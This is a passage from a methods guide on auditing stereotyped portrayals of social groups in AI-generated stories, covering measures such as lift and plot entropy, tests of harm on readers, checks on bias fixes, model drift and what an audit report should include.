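| Texts about one group that are too alike | Find repeated words, but not repeated plots (argument) | Miss it, although distances between whole texts reveal it (evidence) | Finds repeated plots (evidence) |
| How much initiative the characters take | A weak guide (evidence) | Probably a weak guide (argument) | Finds it if the coders have clear rules (evidence) |
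| Who helps whom, and who solves the problem | Miss it when the words are the same (argument) | Miss it (argument) | Finds it (evidence) |
| How the story ends | Miss it unless endings have their own vocabulary (argument) | Miss it (argument) | Finds it, but coders may disagree (evidence) |
| What a text implies or leaves unsaid | Mostly miss it (evidence) | Miss it (argument) | Finds it, but the interpretation is open to dispute (evidence) |

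## Judging and reporting a finding

The finding "The model stereotypes Black women and harms them" combines three claims: the portrayals differ, the difference is unfair, and it harms someone. An auditor can have strong evidence for one and none for the next. The terms are also unsettled. Eleven of the twelve practitioners in *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* mentioned problems with the validity of public tests, such as mislabeled data or conflicting definitions of representational harm.

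### Different, unfair, harmful

Supporting a claim that portrayals differ between texts requires matched prompts, codes that people apply consistently, and a margin of error that accounts for texts that share a prompt. This evidence does not show that the difference is bad.

Most differences may be harmless. Le Jeune and colleagues looked for attributes that were unusually common among characters of one kind, using a ratio called lift:

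lift = P(attribute | group) / P(attribute).

If 10% of all characters worked in finance but 30% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2, and about eight people rated each one. They counted an association as harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype. About 15% were harmful by this standard, including the link between Jewish characters and finance, which 12 of the 23 models produced. The harmless ones included the link between old age and retirement.

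All the raters lived in the United Kingdom and about 90% were white, so Le Jeune and colleagues expect that the raters missed stereotypes familiar only in other countries. A claim of unfairness therefore needs a stated standard, an argument for that standard and the judgment of people who know the group. For bedtime stories, the standard might be that swapping "daughter" for "son" should not restrict the roles available.

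A claim of harm needs evidence about people, and audits of stories usually take that evidence from psychology. Muthukumarana and colleagues write that the stereotyping they found would affect children gradually, and Masoudian and colleagues write that repeated exposure "may shape" children's ideas of gender roles, but both studies measured stories, not children. Shieh and colleagues rely on experiments in which words associated with race or gender activated stereotypes and changed how people behaved. *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities* (2025) cites evidence that how people treat a group correlates with how warm and competent they think it is.

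### Testing harm on people

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested for harm directly in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*. They showed 600 people made-up photo search results containing errors. Some people saw errors that fit a stereotype, such as photos of women that the software had wrongly labeled as containing an oven. Others saw the same error on photos of men, or a neutral error, such as a bowl wrongly detected in photos of women. The researchers then measured participants' beliefs about women, their attitudes toward women, and how they labeled new images. They found no significant differences between the conditions.

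With about 200 people per condition, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.28 standard deviations, and the correction for multiple tests lowered that chance. It could therefore have missed a small effect, and a single session can't show the effects of years of exposure.

People did report feeling harmed. When 100 participants rated errors from 0 (not at all harmful) to 9 (extremely harmful), women rated the stereotypical errors 1.06 points higher than the neutral ones. For men, the difference was 0.18 points and not significant. But reported harm isn't a simple guide to fairness either. In a later experiment, men objected more to some errors that broke a stereotype, such as software detecting lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these reactions may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility to transgender people, and that designers should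 give such reactions less weight.

These results concern labels on photos, and stories may affect people more or less than labels do. In a comparable test, researchers could give some readers ten of a model's usual stories about Black women and others ten stories with a wider range of plots, then ask what they expect of a Black woman they have never met, and ask again some weeks later. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 390 readers per group. The readers should include enough Black women to analyze separately, since the stories may affect them differently.

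An auditor can also hold, as Blodgett and colleagues do, that a demeaning portrayal is harmful in itself. She then doesn't need an experiment on readers, but she should say that she is making a moral judgment about the texts, not predicting their effects.

### Objections to calling a difference unfair

One objection is that a prompt naming a heroine's race asks for a story about race. This is a reasonable reading of "Write a short story about a Black woman", which gives the model no other subject. The auditor can test the objection by adding an unrelated subject, as in "a Black woman whose clock shop floods", and by replacing the stated race with a name. If the Black clockmaker still speaks for her ancestors while the white clockmaker deals with the flood, the objection fails. If the contrast disappears, the finding applies only to users who mention race without giving a subject. The South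 African stories, whose prompts gave only names, suggest that at least some of the contrast would remain.

A stereotype can restrict people even if it is accurate about many of them, which is one reply to the harder objection that a theme such as resilience is true to many Black women's lives. Wang and colleagues asked people why they associated certain objects with women or men. The most common kind of reason (45%) was descriptive, for example that women often carry handbags. When people gave a specific reason why a stereotype was harmful, they usually said that it tells people what they shouldn't do (40%) or should do (26%). Le Jeune and colleagues therefore asked their raters separately whether an association reinforces a harmful stereotype and whether it is common in real life.

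A theme can also be true to life and still appear too often. Women who have shown great resilience also change jobs, fall out with their sisters and take up painting, and stories could be about those things. Short stories by Black women would be a good baseline. If resilience were central to 40% of those and 90% of the model's stories, the model would be exaggerating a real theme.

Others object that treating every group identically can itself erase people. If a developer made all heroines' stories the same apart from their names, Ana's story would no longer mention her ancestors, and a Gujarati family's story would no longer mention khakhra. This is a good argument against requiring identical stories, but not against requiring a comparable range of roles. An auditor can code cultural detail separately from roles to check that a developer who widens the range of roles hasn't removed the detail.

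### Repetition and missing alternatives

The best answer to all three objections is that the unfairness lies in how often a model repeats one role for a group and how rarely it offers others, not in any single story. An auditor can test this by coding the main plot of every story. Suppose she collects 100 stories about each group and finds the following.

| Main plot | White women | Black women |
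|---|---|---|
| Starts a new life | 35 | 5 |
| Carries on a family or community legacy | 20 | 70 |
| Solves a practical problem | 25 | 15 |
| Finds love or friendship | 20 | 10 |

The entropy calculation used for the nationality study gives a variety equivalent to 3.9 equally common plots for white women and 2.5 for Black women. The effect on a reader is easier to picture. Someone who reads ten of the stories about Black women has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of finding no heroine who starts a new life. For ten stories about white women, the chance is about 1%.

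The auditor should decide beforehand what counts as a fair range. She might require that each of the four plots make up at least a tenth, and no more than half, of each group's stories. Under this rule, the columns wouldn't have to match, and legacy could still be more common for Black women.

She should also check whether the model can write the rare plots by asking for one directly: "Write a story about a Black woman who leaves her office job to paint." If the heroine paints because she likes it, the model can write the story but rarely does so unprompted. If most of the stories turn her painting into a tribute to her ancestors, and those about white women don't, the stereotype persists even when a user asks for something else.

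### The same plot for everyone

The most important rival explanation is that models repeat a few plots whoever the story is about, such as the small community saved from a threat in Rettberg and Wigers' national stories. Comparing matched groups guards against this, because repetition that affects both groups equally can't produce a difference between them.

Agreement between models can be misleading for a related reason. Sedaghat Payam compared 51,240 of the StoryScope stories, which five models wrote from the same 10,248 prompts, on 213 features such as how the plot ends. For a yes-or-no feature, the distance between two stories is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, and the distances are averaged over many features. The measure of convergence is

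(D_similar − D_same) / D_similar,

where D_same is the average distance between two models' stories from the same prompt and D_similar is the distance when the prompts are different but similar in meaning.

Stories from the same prompt were 41% closer on average. But when Sedaghat Payam used only prompts with a very similar counterpart, the figure fell to 25%, and to 17% under an even stricter rule. These comparisons cover far fewer prompts (690 and 383), so closer matching may not be the only reason for the drop. Still, the drop suggests that some of the resemblance between models comes from what the prompt asks for. If five models give Black heroines the same role in response to one prompt, their answers are not independent evidence of a stereotype. The auditor should reword the prompt several times before saying that the models share a stereotype.

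Removing the features that a prompt seemed to dictate barely changed the result, but this was a weak check. It removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, and the program's choices in borderline cases often differed from Sedaghat Payam's.

An auditor can adapt the measure to compare groups. She calculates the average distance between stories about the same group (D_within) and between stories about different groups (D_between), always using the same scenario:

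group gap = (D_between − D_within) / D_within.

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.33, stories about different groups are 10% further apart. To see whether chance could produce this gap, she shuffles the group labels within each scenario and recalculates the gap a few thousand times. A gap near zero means the stories about both groups have similar plots, at least on the features she coded. She should still compare the codes one by one, because an average over many features can hide a large difference in who solves the problem.

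Sameness and bias can also occur together. If a model writes only a few plots, which one the heroine gets may depend on her race.

Another rival explanation is that the stereotype belongs to a different attribute from the one in the prompt. Le Jeune and colleagues found harmful associations with Christians in English stories, but they think these reflect stereotypes of working-class immigrants from Latin America. Their method can't separate religion from origin, but an auditor could do so by specifying both in the prompts and varying them independently.

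### What a model can answer and what it narrates

A skewed portrayal might also come from ignorance. Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Knowing Is Not Telling* for nine ethnic communities that live in both southwestern China and neighboring countries. They looked for what they call identity ossification, in which a model turns an identity that crosses borders into a fixed national one.

For each community, they wrote eleven open questions and paired each with a yes-or-no question about the same cross-border connection. They asked the two separately, in English and Chinese, so that the yes-or-no question couldn't influence the longer answer. One model confirmed that Hani people in China and Akha people in Thailand share a culture, but denied any such connection when asked to describe that culture.

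An LLM judge scored the 396 longer answers from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on a scale from 4 to 12, giving higher scores to answers that presented the community as crossing borders. If ignorance were the main cause, answers should have scored higher when the model got the paired fact right. The averages were almost the same, at 8.50 for the 316 answers with a correct fact and 8.35 for the other 80. Three other models also showed no significant difference.

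The comparison doesn't rule out a small effect of knowledge. When each factual question was asked three times, all three answers matched in only 84% of cases, and this inconsistency would make a real relationship harder to detect. The longer answers were also descriptions, not fiction. But the result is consistent with the Indian stories in which models got details wrong that they could often get right in a quiz.

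The models' descriptions of the communities varied a lot by language and model. Ossification appeared in 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers and 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese ones. An auditor therefore can't use a factual quiz to clear a model, and a developer who only adds facts to the training data may not change the stories.

### Checking a fix

Some practitioners in *Gaps Between Research and Practice* said that colleagues didn't value measurements of a harm that nobody knew how to reduce. This creates pressure to report a fix, and the easiest one to report is a change in who appears in the model's output. Finkley and colleagues mention earlier research in which ChatGPT's stories overrepresented women even in some fields stereotypically dominated by men, possibly because of efforts to avoid bias.

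*Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* shows why the auditor has to read the stories again. The researchers asked three models for batches of 24 short stories about meeting people in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted the characters by gender and ethnicity, showed each model its results and asked it to explain them. They then included the explanation in a prompt asking for new stories with equal proportions.

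The results for representation were mixed. The share of occupational groups with equal numbers of women and men rose from 44% to 84% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but fell from 40% to 32% for GPT-4 Turbo. For Llama 3.1, it rose from 32% to 68%, but asking for balance without an explanation raised it to 84%. The method did bring the mix of ethnicity and gender significantly closer to equal in all three models.

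In the published examples from Llama, the same plot appears before and after the fix. Before it, the narrator meets Juan, a Mexican baker who reveals how to make flaky croissants, and Taro, a Japanese chef who reveals how to make sushi rice. After it, the narrator meets Carlos, a Mexican-American baker who demonstrates the crust of his empanadas, and Nneoma, a Nigerian caterer who reveals the secrets of her jollof rice. The characters still exist to teach the narrator something, and the baker now makes Latin American food instead of French pastry. The prompt asked for encounters with professionals, which explains part of the plot but not the choice of dishes.

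Claude's examples look better. Before the fix, an Ethiopian-American character makes injera, while afterwards an Asian woman makes sugar sculptures and a Hispanic man mixes cocktails. A few samples can't show which pattern is typical. The researchers reviewed 1,200 stories for coherence, variety of wording and whether they followed the prompt, but not for the characters' roles. They say a deeper qualitative analysis remains to be done.

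To check a fix, the auditor collects new stories from the old and new versions of the model with the same prompts, including some that the developer didn't use to design the fix. She mixes the stories, hides which version each came from, and has people code them with the original codebook. The main measure is the change in the gap between the groups. Suppose heroines start a new life in 50% of the stories about white women and 30% of those about Black women before the fix, and in 45% and 40% afterwards. The gap has shrunk from 20 points to 5, and a third of that reduction comes from fewer new starts for white women.

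With 100 stories per group and version, the margin of error for that change is about 19 points, so the change could be due to chance. Detecting a change of that size 80% of the time would take about 330 stories per group and version, or 1,320 in all. This is more than an audit of the original gap needs, because the change is calculated from four rates, each with its own uncertainty.

Someone should also read a sample of the new stories without the codebook, because a fix can replace the old pattern with one the codebook doesn't cover, such as refusals or vagueness. For example, when GPT-4o with Canvas revised Amina's story, it removed Lagos but kept her role.

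Le Jeune and colleagues found that telling models not to use stereotypes reduced harmful associations, while asking for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. *Large language models that replace human participants* (2024) examined two other remedies for flattened portrayals of groups, using names to suggest identity and changing the temperature, and concluded that such measures can reduce the harms but not eliminate them.

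### When a finding expires

Even a sound finding may soon describe a model that is no longer available. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated an audit three times over 13 months, with 248,400 calls to models from five providers. In each call, a model read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The founders differed only in name, pronouns and university.

A year after the September 2025 audit, the providers had retired two of the four models, and a hosting platform had withdrawn a third from the service used for the audit. The fourth, GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for graduates of elite universities had fallen from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for founders with French names had disappeared. None of the nine effects changed significantly on its own under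 the strictest test, but the changes were jointly significant (p = 0.005). When Facchini repeated the test five weeks later, the preference for elite graduates was almost unchanged at 0.38.

The general bias was more stable than the specific measurements. Every model preferred elite graduates in every run of the original pitch, but the preference could take a new form. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor gave them only about €9,000 more, but the gap in funding rates rose to 33 percentage points. An auditor who checked only the amounts would have reported an improvement. In stories, a stereotype could similarly move from the adjectives to the ending.

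Providers can withdraw a model without waiting for auditors to finish. Facchini found notice periods ranging from none to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, the provider promised six months and gave three. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The study concerns investment decisions, so stories may change faster or slower. The auditor should still date her conclusions, repeat the audit when a provider announces a change, and run a smaller version regularly to catch unannounced changes. She has to keep the prompts and codebook the same, or she can't tell a change in the model from a change in the audit. An organization that runs a downloaded model on its own computers controls when the model changes.

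### What to report

An audit report should state which of the three claims it makes and give readers enough to check them:

- Prompts: every prompt word for word, with any system instructions and settings. Facchini could rule out a change of wording because the saved prompt files from both years were identical.
- Dates: when each story was generated, and in what order the requests went out.
- Versions: the model name in the request, the name returned with the response, and the means of access. Facchini's 2025 records lack the returned name, which leaves some doubt about which model answered.
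- Selection rule: how many stories the model wrote and refused, how many people read closely, and how the auditor chose those stories and the quotations.
- Codebook: the final version with its date, the borderline cases and any later changes.
- Coders' backgrounds: what the coders know about the groups, and any experience that may have shaped the audit. Sun and colleagues at first accepted annotators who either belonged to a community or had training in ethnology. They later required both, because members didn't always know about their community's ties across the border.
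- Agreement: the results for each code and group, with separate figures for an LLM coder.
- Counterexamples: how many stories go against the finding, where the auditor looked for them, and at least one of them quoted at length.
- Texts: all the stories with their codes, and the original coding sheets. Sedaghat Payam kept the final labels but not the original sheets or a full record of the review, so other researchers can't fully check how the labels came about.
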